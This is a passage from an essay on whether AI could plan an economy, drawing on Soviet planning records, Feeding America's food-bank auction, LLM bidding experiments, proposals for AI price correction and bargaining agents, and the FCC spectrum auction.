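Gosplan, the Soviet state planning committee, had to match supply and demand every year for thousands of materials and products. According to *Material Balances*, it first sent provisional targets, called control figures, down through the hierarchy to enterprises, which replied with the supplies they would need. For each good, the planners then listed where it would come from and who would use it. If the uses exceeded the supply, they raised a target or cut somebody's share. This upset the balances for other goods, so they had to adjust those too. Leontief's equation can be used to calculate these adjustments, but for decades Gosplan's staff did most of this work by hand and could not follow the effects very far.

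Soviet planners coped by planning in broad categories. In 1973 Gosplan worked out balances for 1,943 items, which made up 70% of industrial production, according to P2P Foundation's *Material Balance Planning*. It kept the tightest control over a short list of critical goods, whose allocation also needed the approval of the Council of Ministers, as *Funded Commodities* explains. But there were millions of distinct goods, so a single category could cover very different products. Merchants and Mechanics' *An Economic History of Russia* (2017) gives the example of farm machinery, which includes ploughs, harrows and milking machines. A factory with a broad target could choose what to make within it, and often had reason to choose badly, because targets in tonnes rewarded heavy products and targets in roubles rewarded expensive materials.

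An AI could set a separate target for every type of ball bearing, so these crude categories are weak evidence against AI planning. The false reports that planners received are more relevant.

### Measuring the lies

A Soviet factory director who missed the monthly target by one percentage point lost a bonus worth 20% to 50% of basic salary. *Forging Success* (Harrison, 2010) uses records from once-secret archives to measure how much false output managers reported to avoid this loss. The records cover 59 trials from 1946 and 1947, and 88 cases between 1943 and 1962 that Communist Party investigators considered genuine instances of false reporting. Among the records that give an amount, the false output averaged 25% of the plan in the trials and 22% in the party's cases.

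We can't apply these averages to Soviet factories in general, because they cover only frauds that came to light, and officials probably picked out the more serious ones. Emigrants who had worked in the Soviet economy told earlier researchers that small exaggerations were common and large ones were rare.

The cases help explain why inspections often failed. A buyer would notice missing goods at once, so a seller who invented output usually needed the buyer's help. Local officials also helped, because their careers depended on the same targets. In August 1943 a tank factory in Chelyabinsk reported that it had met its monthly target, but it did not meet it until 15 September. By the end of September it was 44% short of the next target. The provincial party secretary knew this, but told the director to make up the difference quietly by 5 October. On 2 October the factory again reported that it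 had met its target. It then won third prize in a national competition, and its workers, who knew the reports were false, began to grumble.

An AI planner could avoid relying on officials who benefit from reporting good news, and could check reports against photographs, deliveries and electricity use. Photographs would have been enough to expose what happened in Chelyabinsk at the end of 1960, when city leaders accepted 36 apartment blocks as finished although they lacked floors, plaster and heating, and some had no roofs.

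Many Soviet managers kept secret stocks of materials and equipment in case supplies failed or targets rose. Harrison found only a few prosecutions or investigations for this, and suggests that the reserves may have worked so well that they rarely attracted attention. The archives therefore contain the least evidence about hidden reserves, which would also be the hardest form of deception for an AI to detect.

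### Fast growth, then slow

Despite all this, the Soviet economy grew quickly for decades. *The rise and decline of the Soviet economy* (Allen, 2001) gives the following average growth rates, where productivity means output per unit of labour, capital and land combined.

| Period | Output, % a year | Capital, % a year | Productivity, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1928–40 | 5.8 | 9.0 | 1.7 |
| 1950–60 | 5.7 | 9.5 | 1.6 |
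| 1960–70 | 5.2 | 8.0 | 1.5 |
| 1970–75 | 3.7 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| 1975–80 | 2.6 | 6.8 | −0.4 |
| 1980–85 | 2.0 | 6.3 | −0.5 |

Allen considers the Soviet Union arguably the second most successful economy in the world between 1928 and 1970, after Japan, as measured by output per person. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that planners cannot direct production rationally at all. But the growth required enormous investment. Easterly and Fischer (1995) found in *The Soviet Economic Decline* that Soviet growth from 1960 to 1989 was the worst in the world after they adjusted for investment and workforce skills.

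The early growth also came with famine and terror, but Allen's simulations suggest that these did not cause it. Forcing peasants onto collective farms raised the capital stock outside agriculture by only about 8% by 1939. Growth depended more on planners using steel and machinery to make more of both, and giving factories enough credit to employ people who had little productive work in the countryside. Planning this was relatively easy because the country needed more of almost everything and could copy production methods from abroad.

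Economists disagree about why growth then slowed. Many blame weak incentives to innovate. A manager who switched to a new product would interrupt production and might lose the monthly bonus. Allen objects that these incentives were much the same in the 1950s, so they can't easily explain a sharp decline around 1970. But this objection isn't decisive, because weak incentives to innovate may do little harm while an economy can grow by putting spare workers into new factories, and they matter more once everybody has a job.

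Easterly and Fischer find that the slowdown in Soviet growth can be explained without a fall in productivity growth, if machines were a poor substitute for workers and each additional machine added less than the last. *Life Cycle of the Centrally Planned Economy* instead estimates that productivity growth did fall, from a peak of 2.8% a year in the 1950s to below zero by the 1980s.

Allen mainly blames bad investment decisions. Japan built large new steel mills on the coast, while Soviet leaders increasingly spent money on modernising old plants. Between 1975 and 1985, the Soviet iron and steel industry's capital grew by 55% and its workforce by 9%, but its output grew by only 10%. The leaders also put huge sums into Siberian mines and oil fields, and moved researchers from civilian to military work.

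If Allen is right, a planner with better judgement could have prevented much of the slowdown, and an AI might have that judgement. But the mistake did so much damage partly because nobody outside the government could build a rival steel mill.

### Planning for a narrow aim

The United States planned part of its economy during the Second World War. At first, officials gave military orders priority ratings, and suppliers had to fill the highest-rated orders first. Purchasing officers gave up nothing by asking for a high rating. Soon the top-rated orders required more metal than was available, and officials had to create even higher ratings.

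In 1943 the War Production Board switched to the Controlled Materials Plan. Every quarter the Board estimated the supply of steel, copper and aluminium and divided it among the Army, the Navy and several other agencies. Each agency shared its allotment among its main contractors, and they passed some of it on to their suppliers. If the Navy used more steel for one ship, it had less for others, so it had a reason to request only what each ship needed. The government kept this system until the end of the war.

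The board's task was much easier than planning a whole economy. It concentrated on three metals that limited nearly all weapons production, and left private firms to organise most of the work for profit. People broadly agreed on the main aim, and engineers could calculate how much metal a ship required. Households went without new cars. The plan is good evidence that a central authority can manage a few shortages for a few years, but we can learn little from it about deciding what millions of households should have in peacetime.

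Chile's Project Cybersyn, begun in the early 1970s under the socialist president Salvador Allende, was meant to help people manage nationalised industry. Factories sent production figures by telex to Santiago, where a computer looked for unusual changes that might need attention. Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, describes it as a feedback system in which people still made the decisions, not as proof that anyone could optimise a national economy. A military coup ended the project in 1973, before it could be tested for long.

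### The charity that replaced its plan with bidding

Feeding America passes donated food to about 210 regional food banks in the United States. The charity and the food banks all want to feed poor people, so its experience offers a test of planning where motives are good. Until 2005, the charity assigned the food centrally. *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (Prendergast, 2017) describes this system and the market that replaced it, which Prendergast helped design.

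Under the old system, food banks waited in a queue, ordered by how much food each had received relative to the number of poor people in its area. The charity called the food bank at the front, offered it a truckload, and gave it four to six hours to answer. Refusing a load counted against a food bank as much as accepting one.

This achieved what the charity intended, since a food bank with 1% more need received about 1% more food. But the rule treated all food alike. Feeding America also supplied only about a quarter of the food banks' food and knew little about the rest. The Idaho food bank, for example, was offered potatoes when its warehouse was already full of them.

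A committee of food bank directors, charity staff and academics spent more than a year on a replacement. Some directors distrusted markets. One of them, John Arnold, told Prendergast: "I am a socialist. That's why I run a food bank." The committee also worried that real money would favour food banks with wealthy supporters. It therefore created a currency called shares, which food banks can spend only on food within the system. The system works as follows:

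1. The charity gives each food bank shares in proportion to the need in its area.
2. Twice each weekday, food banks make sealed bids for truckloads. The highest bidder wins and pays its bid.
3. Overnight, the charity returns all the shares spent that day to the food banks, again in proportion to need.
4. If the supply of food grows, the charity creates more shares, so that prices stay roughly stable.

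Small food banks can borrow shares and bid jointly for a truckload. A food bank with too much of something can sell it to the others. Bids can be negative, so a food bank can earn shares by taking a load that nobody wants. Prendergast preferred that winners pay the second-highest bid, which encourages honest bidding, but the rest of the committee thought it clearer for winners to pay their own bids.

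Food banks valued some foods far more than others. A pound of cereal cost as much as 49 pounds of fresh produce, because most food banks already had plenty of produce from other donors. Food banks also chose very different mixtures from one another. The old system would have given the average food bank 1.91 million pounds of cheaper foods and 0.57 million pounds of more expensive ones each year. Food banks with good local supplies gave up about 760,000 pounds of the cheaper foods for about 110,000 pounds of the more expensive ones, while those with poor local supplies gave up about 60,000 pounds of the more expensive foods for about 390,000 pounds of the cheaper ones.

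These figures assume that both groups spent the same proportion of their shares, but the better-supplied food banks left more unspent, which lowered prices for everybody else. With that difference included, the poorly supplied food banks received 66% more cheap food and 10% more expensive food than under the old system. Arnold became one of the market's strongest supporters.

The supply of food also rose. Prendergast (2016), in a draft of *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks*, reports an increase of 50 million pounds in the first seven months, on a base of about 140 million. About 12 million pounds a year came from food banks selling their own surpluses. Bidding probably also increased supply by letting the charity place food faster and so accept more donations. But no food banks kept the old system for comparison, and people may have donated more because of Hurricane Katrina, which struck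 less than two months after the change.

*The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (Prendergast, 2022), the version of the study published six years later, estimates that the new choices raised the value of the food by 21%, or $115 million a year. Food banks also saved $16 million a year by choosing food closer to them.

### What made the bidding work

In *Choice by Design*, Altmann used 26,617 auctions from 2014 to 2017 to estimate how each food bank's needs changed from day to day, then simulated the old system, the new one and two alternatives in between. The table gives each system's value as an equivalent amount of food under the present system.

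| How the charity allocates food | Value, in tons a day |
|---|---|
| Offers each load to about ten food banks in turn | 215 |
| Offers each load to every food bank in turn | 232 |
| Auctions each load separately as it arrives | 270 |
| Auctions the day's loads together | 320 |

The whole change was worth 105 tons a day, or about a third of the food supplied. The estimates for the individual steps are much less certain. Reaching every food bank accounts for 17 tons of the gain, and a planner could do that with better communications. Another 38 tons come from bids that show how badly each food bank wants a load.

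The largest part, 50 tons, comes from handling many loads at once, which lets food banks see what else is available before they commit. In the old queue, they accepted loads about three times as readily because they didn't know when the next offer would come. A planner could also assign a day's loads together, but Altmann's simulation still uses bids at this step, so we don't know how much a planner could gain without them.

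The old queue was a crude plan and perhaps too easy to beat. Prendergast calculated that the charity could have designed a somewhat better one, for instance by giving food banks in needier areas less food of higher quality. But with the information the charity had, even that plan would have done much worse than bidding.

An AI could have much more information than Feeding America had. Altmann attributes about 93% of the otherwise unexplained variation in bidding to changes in what food banks had in stock, though that estimate depends on the model because Altmann had to infer the stocks from the bids. Scanners and a shared database could give an AI this stock information without any bidding. Feeding America's experience is therefore strong evidence that good intentions don't make up for missing local information, but weaker evidence against a planner that has that information.

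The food banks seem to like making their own choices. Feeding America offered to bid on behalf of any food bank that found the system difficult, but by 2017 none had accepted, except briefly when a director was on holiday. The auctions were still running twice a day in November 2025, according to Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025).

The case covers only part of what an economy does, because the food has already been produced and the charity still decides centrally how much each food bank can spend. Prendergast adds that the currency works because over a million pounds of food arrive every day and food banks expect to take part for years. Food banks can save their shares for another day if they don't like today's loads, but patients who need an operation this week couldn't wait in the same way.

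### A simulated planner

A simulation could compare a planner and a market under the same conditions, including production. Fernández Salguero's program creates imaginary economies with 150 sectors and 140 firms. The planner sees demand with an average error of about 3%, calculates each sector's output from a Leontief table, and prioritizes essential goods. In the market, firms and prices adjust over ten rounds. The program also includes an enhanced market with steadier prices and larger backup supplies.

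The program combines 11 kinds of harm, such as shortages, inequality and pollution, into one measure of loss. Across ten economies, the average loss was 0.10 for the planner, 0.31 for the market and 0.27 for the enhanced market. The planner also had the lowest loss in five more economies meant as a check, and in another hundred that Fernández Salguero generated later.

But Fernández Salguero's own audit found that the program strongly favoured the planner:

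- Only the planner used the table of what each sector needs from the others. Firms in the market didn't buy inputs from one another at all.
- The program assigned firms to sectors at random, and they could not move. In a sample economy, 61 of the 150 sectors, or 40.7%, had no firm. This was not bad luck, because the expected number is 150 × (149/150)^140, or about 59.
- The program treated all the planner's output as if it reached final users. In the earlier example of coal and steel, it would have credited the planner with all 200 tonnes of coal, although producers used up 50 of them.
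- It set the planner's violations of people's rights to zero in advance.

Running the program on more economies can't correct these faults, because every economy it simulates has them. In a real market, a sector with customers and no producers would offer an obvious profit to the first firm to enter it. The results therefore give almost no support to planning. The program may still be a useful starting point for a version in which both sides use the same technology and firms can enter new sectors.

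### AI models as managers and bidders

Other trials use real AI models on real tasks. In 2026 the writer Rohit Krishnan compared three ways of organising the models on five coding problems, five reasoning problems and five tasks that involved combining material, and reported the results in Strange Loop Canon's *Why Coase needs Hayek*.

In one arrangement, a strong model worked alone. In another, it acted as a manager that split each task among three other models, criticised their answers and revised the result. In the market, three models bid for each task, and if the winner's answer was poor, another model could try.

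| Arrangement | Average score out of 10 | Score on reasoning | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models bid for tasks | 7.2 | 7.1 | $1.34 |
| One model works alone | 7.2 | 5.1 | $1.69 |
| One model manages three others | 6.7 | 5.2 | $5.33 |

The market outperformed the manager and cost a quarter as much. Its advantage in reasoning came largely from one probability problem, which only the market runs got right. Since the market and the single model had the same average overall, the single model must have done about a point better on the other ten tasks. Krishnan thinks the single model did well at coding because one model could keep track of the whole program. In four of the 15 coding runs, the market failed to assign the work to any model.

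Krishnan attributes the market's success mainly to second attempts by different models. The bidding was poor because models don't accurately predict what they are good at. *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) measured this by asking six models to predict whether they could fix each of 93 software problems. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both succeeded 81% of the time, but GPT-5.2 had predicted 63% on average and Gemini 3 Pro had predicted 93%. Gemini 3 Pro also predicted that it would process about 1,800 tokens, the small pieces of text that determine a model's cost, but it processed about 56,000.

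Fradkin and Krishnan then let the six models bid for 50 of these problems. The market solved 29, while GPT-5.2 working alone under the same rules solved 24. To test whether bidding explained the difference, they replaced it with a central model that assigned each problem to one of the six models. Under this planner, the models solved 27. A repeat of the market solved 23, partly because the overconfident Gemini won too much of the work. When the bidders received a summary of their own past performance before bidding, the market solved 28.

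Two runs of the same market therefore differed by six problems, more than the gap between the planner and either run, so the test can't show which arrangement is better. It does suggest why the manager in Krishnan's smaller test did so badly. The planner in *MarketBench* only chose who would do each job, whereas Krishnan's manager also had to divide the job up and put the pieces back together. Most of the extra cost may have come from this additional work rather than from central control.

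Neither trial was a full market, because the models didn't pay for their own computing or keep any profit. A model that bid too confidently lost nothing, whereas in a real market its owner would lose money and have a reason to correct it. Both trials also used models such as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since replaced with the GPT-6 series. Stronger models might predict their own performance better and so bid better, but a stronger planner might also predict their performance for them.

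Even a large, repeated version of these tests would leave out most of what makes running an economy difficult. Somebody had already decided which tasks were worth doing, and solving one used up nothing that another needed. The tests are more informative about how an organisation should divide work among its AIs. An AI planner could hold auctions among its own workers, much as Feeding America does among food banks, without letting any of them own a factory.

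## Designs in which an AI corrects or runs markets

An AI could improve markets without replacing them. It could let owners trade freely but adjust the prices they agree on, make deals on people's behalf, or do the calculations for a complicated auction. These designs let people keep using knowledge that a planner would struggle to collect, though most of the designs still depend on facts that somebody has a reason to hide.

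### Three versions of Max

In a thought experiment, Parson imagines an AI called Max with unlimited computing power and asks what job it should do. People still choose what to consume, many things remain scarce, and firms still exist, run by people or other AIs. Max has authority over dealings between firms, and between firms and their customers.

In one version, Max orders quantities. It delivers each firm's materials and tells the firm what to make, and because its computing is unlimited, all the deliveries match. Parson rejects this version because managers could still serve themselves in any way they could conceal. Stricter orders would leave them less to conceal, but would also leave less reason to have managers. (Weitzman's case for ordering quantities took it for granted that producers would carry out the order.)

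In another version, Max announces a price for everything, including wages, and firms decide how much to buy and make. They keep their profits, so a manager who finds a cheaper material gains by using it. But to choose prices that balance supply and demand, Max needs all the information that trading would have revealed. If it succeeds, most of its prices will be those traders would have reached without it.

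Parson therefore prefers a version in which people trade first and Max then adds a tax or subsidy to the price, which buyers and sellers see before they commit. Economists call such taxes Pigouvian, after Arthur Pigou, who proposed charging people for the harm they do to others. This version of Max gets most of its information from the market and concentrates on what the market leaves out. People can still refuse any trade.

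### One corrected price

Suppose a data centre has to run on diesel generators during a power shortage. The generators cost $250 per megawatt-hour to run, and their fumes do $100 of harm to the neighbours per megawatt-hour. The data centre has urgent jobs that need 30 megawatt-hours and are worth $1,000 per megawatt-hour, and routine jobs that need 40 megawatt-hours and are worth $300 per megawatt-hour.

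| Rule | Megawatt-hours used | Gain from the jobs after fuel | Harm to neighbours | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 70 | $24,500 | $7,000 | $17,500 |
| Tax of $100 | 30 | $22,500 | $3,000 | $19,500 |
| Ban on generators | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Without a tax, the owner runs the routine jobs for a profit of $50 per megawatt-hour and ignores the $100 of harm. The tax raises the cost of running the generators to $350, so the owner postpones the routine jobs and runs only the urgent ones.

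Max doesn't need to know what any of the jobs are worth. Its estimate of the harm can be fairly rough here, because any tax between $50 and $750 leads to the same decision. Errors would matter more if the data centre had many jobs worth close to $350.

An ordinary fuel tax is the same everywhere, even though a generator does far less harm in a desert than beside a school. Max could vary the tax by place and hour. Parson also wants Max to estimate harm over a wide range of output, which would help in cases like the smoky factory and the laundry, where small price changes could leave a town in the worse of two stable outcomes. Max might still barely change most prices, because a few goods, such as fossil fuels, toxic chemicals and fertiliser, may cause most of the harm.

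### Parson's worries

Parson considers data the weakest part of the design. Large companies already use algorithms to direct their supply chains, which suggests that production data exist. Parson assumes that better sensors and well-designed rewards can deal with skills that people can't describe, but admits this is open to dispute.

Correcting market prices takes less data than calculating them, but Max can't always trust the prices it starts from. A seller may know much more than the buyer about the product. People may also bargain differently once they expect a correction. For example, if Max pays half the cost of a treatment because it stops a disease from spreading, the clinic may raise its price. To detect this, Max would have to work out for itself what some treatments should cost, and would lose part of the advantage of using market prices.

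Encouraging innovation is even harder. Parson wants Max to take the extra profits that firms earn from market power, so that a company gains nothing by shutting a power plant to raise prices. But high profits also reward people who launch products that nobody else believed in. Taking Sony's profits from the Walkman would have discouraged the next person with such an idea. Parson suggests paying inventors with prizes, wages or a premium each time somebody uses their work. Max could also encourage small experiments by making unusual products temporarily cheaper and watching who bought them.

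That might work for a new flavour or style of clothing. For larger advances, Max might have to do research itself, which would be a much bigger job than adjusting prices. Parson worries that Max's inventions could discourage human inventors, and that society might change less if people had fewer frustrations to overcome.

Parson also hopes that Max could raise taxes without discouraging any trade. If a buyer would pay up to $100 for a chair and the seller would accept $60, Max could take $20 of the $40 gain and both would still want to trade. But Max would have to know both figures, and the buyer and seller would have good reason to hide them. The tax would also make sellers less keen to find cheaper ways of making chairs, because Max would take part of the savings.

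Adjusting each trade separately also creates a political danger. Max could charge poor buyers less, or tax firms whose managers make workers miserable. Parson fears that somebody would then want to tax people for being grumpy or for having unpopular religious beliefs.

Somebody would also have to decide what Max aims for. It may not need a social welfare function if it only corrects clear harms and divides the gains from each trade by a simple rule, such as an equal split, but it does need one if it also considers things outside the trade, such as how wealthy the buyer and seller are. Parson suggests that a legislature or a jury of randomly selected citizens could set four numbers: how much extra weight to give the worst-off, how much to value the future, how cautious to be about risk, and how to weigh consumption against things such as a clean environment.

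People could debate those four numbers, but turning them into a tax on a litre of diesel would require many technical decisions. Max would remove many small opportunities to profit from market power but create a single much larger one, because anybody who could influence those decisions even slightly might become enormously rich. Parson therefore considers capture by special interests the biggest risk in setting Max's goal.

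### Letting neighbours bargain

A different approach lets the people affected put their own price on the harm. In 1960 the British economist Ronald Coase argued that preventing a harm such as noise also hurts the person causing it. A loud party keeps a neighbour awake, but a rule against it would spoil the host's evening. The useful question is which loss is greater, and the host and neighbour can settle that without a regulator if they can bargain easily. However, bargaining usually takes too much time and effort.

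In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (September 2025), Krier proposes giving everyone an AI agent that knows their preferences and bargains for them. Krier works on AI policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. In one of his examples, a delivery truck's agent either pays residents a "clean air fee" or sends the truck another way. Suppose driving down a street of 40 households would save $3. If each household's agent asks for 5 cents, the total is $2 and the truck's agent pays it. If one family has a child with asthma and its agent asks for $2 instead, the total is $3.95 and the truck takes another route. Nobody outside the street has to estimate the harm, whereas Max would have to.

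In *Seb Krier on AGI, the Coasean Singularity, and EDM*, Benzell and Fradkin asked Krier how this would work for noise. He suggested keeping an 11 p.m. curfew but letting people trade around it. Before 11, the host has a right to make noise and the neighbour can pay for quiet. After 11, the neighbour has a right to quiet and the host can pay to make noise. For example, if another hour of the party is worth $80 to the host, the host could offer the neighbour up to $80 to let it continue.

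| What quiet is worth to the neighbour | Before 11 p.m. | After 11 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| $120 | Neighbour pays about $100 and the party stops | No deal, and the party stops |
| $50 | No deal, and the party continues | Host pays about $65 and the party continues |

The starting right determines who pays, but the person who cares more about the hour gets their way in all four cases. A curfew without bargaining would get two of the four wrong. Before 11, it would let the party continue when quiet was worth $120, and after 11, it would stop the party when quiet was worth only $50.

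### Where bargaining breaks down

Starting rights matter more when one person is poor. Suppose the neighbour would need $120 to put up with the noise but can afford only $60 for quiet. Before 11 the party continues, because $60 isn't enough to stop it. After 11 it stops, because the host won't pay $120. Both outcomes are efficient given who has the right, so we can't use efficiency to decide who should have it.

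Krier accepts this and would start from existing law, which democratic politics could then change. He adds that people often demand more to give up a right than they would pay to obtain it, even apart from differences in wealth. He leaves open whether agents should correct for this tendency or respect it.

A right to make noise also gives people a reason to threaten noise they don't want to make. A host who would rather go to bed could collect $100 by planning a party and agreeing to cancel it.

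Easier bargaining doesn't stop people hiding information either. The host's agent has a reason to say that the party is worth $110, and the neighbour's agent can't check whether that's true. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem applies to fast agents as well as people, so without a subsidy some worthwhile deals would still fail. Krier suggests using cryptography to keep people's preferences private, but that wouldn't stop people exaggerating them.

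Deals that need many people's consent are the hardest. A developer might be willing to pay up to $1.5 million for permission to put up an ugly building, and 100 homeowners might each be willing to accept $10,000. The deal could benefit everybody. But each owner knows that the developer can't build without them, and if they all hold out for $16,000, the total is $1.6 million and the developer gives up.

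Krier proposes a voluntary bargaining club. Each owner privately enters the least they would accept, and software makes the developer a single offer. Krier argues that owners would gain nothing by overstating their minimum, because every owner receives the same amount and a higher figure only risks losing the deal.

This is right if nobody's figure affects the payment, for example if the developer offers everyone $15,000 and the software only checks whether they all accept. But if the software calculates the payment from the owners' figures and all of them must agree, the highest figure determines what everyone receives, so the owner who entered it has a reason to exaggerate. Even with a fixed offer of $15,000, one owner who truly wouldn't accept less than $20,000 can block the building.

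Krier has tougher remedies for this. An owner who claims a home is worth $10 million would pay tax on that value, or $100,000 a year at a 1% rate. A group that blocked a building would compensate others for what they lost, such as people who would have paid lower rents. These charges would discourage bluffing, but they would also penalise someone who really hated the building. A public authority would have to impose them, so the bargaining would no longer be fully voluntary.

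Krier doesn't expect bargaining to replace the state. Courts would still have to enforce contracts, and nobody can sensibly bargain with a terrorist who wants to release a pathogen.

### What happens when everybody has an agent

*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) examines how AI agents would change transaction costs, the costs of using a market. These include finding out prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that the other side keeps its promises. An agent could do much of this for the price of some computing. For example, it could negotiate with dozens of landlords at once, and start work in January 2026 on a rental for the summer of 2027.

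Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist partly because using markets is expensive. If AI agents make it cheap, firms may buy more from outsiders and organise less work by instruction. AI could therefore reduce the amount of planning inside firms, though it could also increase it.

But making a task easier for each person can make things harder for everybody else. When AI makes it easy to apply for jobs, employers receive so many applications that they find it harder to pick the right candidate. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that some websites may have to charge people to post, because posting no longer takes the effort that used to discourage frivolous messages. A reader who replied to Krier's essay at the Cosmos Institute made the related point that the trouble people take can show how much they care. Somebody who spends an evening at a council meeting about noise probably minds the noise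 a lot, whereas sending an agent to complain takes almost no effort.

Agents would also make it easier to pretend to be many people. On the street with the clean air fee, one resident could invent 50 neighbours and collect their payments too, unless the system checked identities. Sellers might respond to agents by making their prices harder to compare. Shahidi and colleagues note that many economists once expected the internet to eliminate price differences for the same reason that agents might, but it largely didn't.

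Some people's agents will also be better than others'. In the interview with Benzell and Fradkin, Krier described an experiment called Project Deal, in which the AI company Anthropic let agents trade household items on its employees' behalf. As he remembered it, people with more capable models got better deals, and those with weaker models didn't realise what they had missed. Everyone was apparently happy, but Fradkin pointed out that people clearing out unwanted things may be glad just to get rid of them.

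Krier expects the advantage of a better agent to shrink as models improve, and proposes vouchers so that poor people can afford one. Vouchers wouldn't help much if the agent worked for someone other than its user. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that people bring with them from agents that a shopping site provides. The site's agent may have better data, but may also steer customers towards whatever earns the site most.

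### Paying for results

Even if every customer has an agent, a large company may not bargain with it. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Market Intermediaries* (June 2025) argues that Google has no reason to manage a billion different contracts worth $20 each. Edelman and Klingefjord's AI intermediaries would each represent many customers, so that a supplier would find it worth negotiating, and would pay the supplier according to how much the customers benefited.

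Edelman and Klingefjord think markets often reward the wrong thing because contracts use whatever is easy to measure. A mechanic charges by the hour, and an app earns money from the time people spend on it. Some industries already pay for results. Airlines can pay for maintenance based on whether their aircraft can fly, and cloud computing contracts often tie payment to how reliably the service runs. These contracts work because both sides can measure the result cheaply. Edelman and Klingefjord hope AI could make it affordable to measure other results, such as whether an app helped someone make friends, by interviewing people.

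The main example is car repair. The intermediary learns what drivers want, groups similar drivers together, and invites repair shops to bid for them. Each bid specifies a higher payment if the repair lasts than if it fails. The intermediary then allocates the work, and it or a lender advances money to the shops while they wait for the results.

Suppose shops can choose between two contracts. One shop's repairs last 90% of the time and another's last half the time.

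| Contract | If the repair lasts | If it fails | Average for the better shop | Average for the worse shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large difference | $500 | $100 | $460 | $300 |
| Small difference | $400 | $300 | $390 | $350 |

The better shop earns more from the contract with the large difference in pay between a repair that lasts and one that fails, while the worse shop earns more from the other contract, so each shop's choice reveals how good it expects its work to be. The intermediary doesn't need to know anything about engines, but it does need to know whether the car broke down again. Shops might bribe drivers to hide a failure. They would also bear some risk they can't control, since a good repair may fail if the driver never changes the oil.

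The Cosmos Institute objects that somebody must turn "benefit" into criteria that a system can measure. Most users would never inspect these criteria, yet payments throughout the market would depend on them. People could switch between competing intermediaries, but they would then be choosing between rival theories of what was good for them, and the Institute doubts that this is better than choosing between products.

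This problem is worse for some products than for others. Most drivers agree that a repaired car should run, but it is far less clear how to score a friendship or a good evening out. People also know whether they enjoyed an evening, so an intermediary has less to add there. An intermediary could help most with things customers can't judge, such as car repairs or medical treatment, but then they may also be unable to judge the intermediary. Edelman and Klingefjord propose audited non-profit intermediaries with open methods, which would help if the auditors could check results independently, for instance from breakdown records.

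They planned to test the idea in the summer of 2025 by matching 200 people with social events, a much harder case than cars. In August the Meaning Alignment Institute was looking for people to test a social app for this research.

### An auction that needed a computer

A design that combines bidding with heavy computation has already worked on a large scale. In 2016 and 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission held an "incentive auction" to move radio frequencies from television to mobile internet. It paid some television stations to give up their channels, fit the remaining stations into fewer channels, and sold the freed frequencies to wireless companies.

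Neither side of the market could have arranged this alone. Nearby stations interfere with each other if they use the same channel, so clearing a block of frequencies meant reassigning stations across the whole country. Checking whether a set of stations will fit into the remaining channels is like colouring a map with a limited number of colours so that no neighbouring areas match, and no known method does this quickly in every case.

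The commission bought stations as follows:

1. It offered each participating station a high price to give up its channel, then lowered the prices in rounds.
2. If an owner refused a lower price, the station stayed on the air and the commission had to find a channel for it.
3. Before lowering a station's price, a program checked whether that station could still fit in with all those staying on the air.
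4. If the program couldn't find a way to fit it in, the price stopped falling, and the commission bought the station at that price if the auction succeeded.

Suppose three stations in one town all interfere with one another and only two channels remain. Their owners would go off the air for $10 million, $20 million and $40 million. When the price offered falls below $40 million, the owner who values broadcasting most refuses it and keeps a channel. When it falls below $20 million, the next owner does the same. Both channels are now taken, so the last owner receives about $20 million to go off the air. That owner never had to reveal that $10 million would have been enough, and couldn't have gained by pretending to want more.

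When the program ran out of time, the commission treated the station as one that wouldn't fit and stopped lowering its price. A timeout could therefore lead the commission to overpay, but not to promise a channel that didn't exist.

The auction also helped determine how much spectrum to clear. The commission first tried for 126 megahertz, but the stations' prices came to about $86 billion and the wireless companies offered only about $23 billion. After two more failed attempts, it settled on 84 megahertz. It paid 175 stations about $10 billion and raised nearly $20 billion. A planner with the same program could have worked out which stations would fit together, but not which owners would accept the least money for their channels.

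The auction had weaknesses that a better program wouldn't have fixed. A company with several stations could keep one out of the auction to raise the price of the others, much as the owner of several power plants can gain by shutting one. Viewers of a station that closed couldn't bid, so their loss affected the result only if the owner cared about it. The commission also had to set the rules, including who owned what at the start.

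### Choosing between the designs

| Design | Who sets prices | Who owns | What the AI or program must know | What is likely to fail first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max orders quantities | Max, for final goods only | Firms' owners, with little control | Every firm's capacity and needs | Managers' honesty |
| Max sets prices | Max | Firms' owners | Supply and demand for every good | Prices of unusual or new goods |
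| Max corrects prices | Traders, then Max | Firms' owners | How much each trade harms or helps others | Limits on what counts as a harm |
| Personal agents bargain | The people affected | Private owners, whose rights the law defines | What its own user wants | Deals that need many people's consent |
| Intermediaries pay for results | Suppliers' bids and measured results | Private suppliers | How much customers benefited | The measure of benefit |
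| Incentive auction | Owners' choices under the auction's rules | Stations and wireless companies, under licence | Which stations fit together | Bids from owners of several stations |

A city could use several of these designs at once. Two neighbours can bargain over a noisy evening, because only they have to agree. A tax is more practical when a million people breathe the same fumes, because no single resident can hold out for a huge payment. An auction makes sense when the plans of many owners have to fit together.

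Personal agents could also improve the tax. Parson imagines an assistant that knows its user well but gives Max only the information Max needs, such as how badly fumes affect that person's health. People could still exaggerate the harm in the hope of cleaner air, but one report among a million would hardly change the tax. A single homeowner out of 100 has far more influence, since one refusal can block a building project.

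## Whose values a plan would serve

Two neighbours can bargain over an hour of noise without agreeing on how much parties matter. A planner for a whole economy has to settle such questions. If there isn't enough electricity for both homes and a smelter, it needs a ranking of outcomes to decide which to supply, and it needs one for housing, hospitals and working hours too.

### A journey without a destination

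Hayek argued in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that a single plan for all economic activity presupposes a "complete ethical code" that gives every need of every person its place. He thought no such code existed, because people in a free society have never had a reason to draw one up. One family can spend its savings on a holiday while the family next door mends its roof, and neither has to convince the other. If the state owned all the labour and materials, somebody would have to decide how many of each to provide, a question on which most people have no view and the rest disagree.

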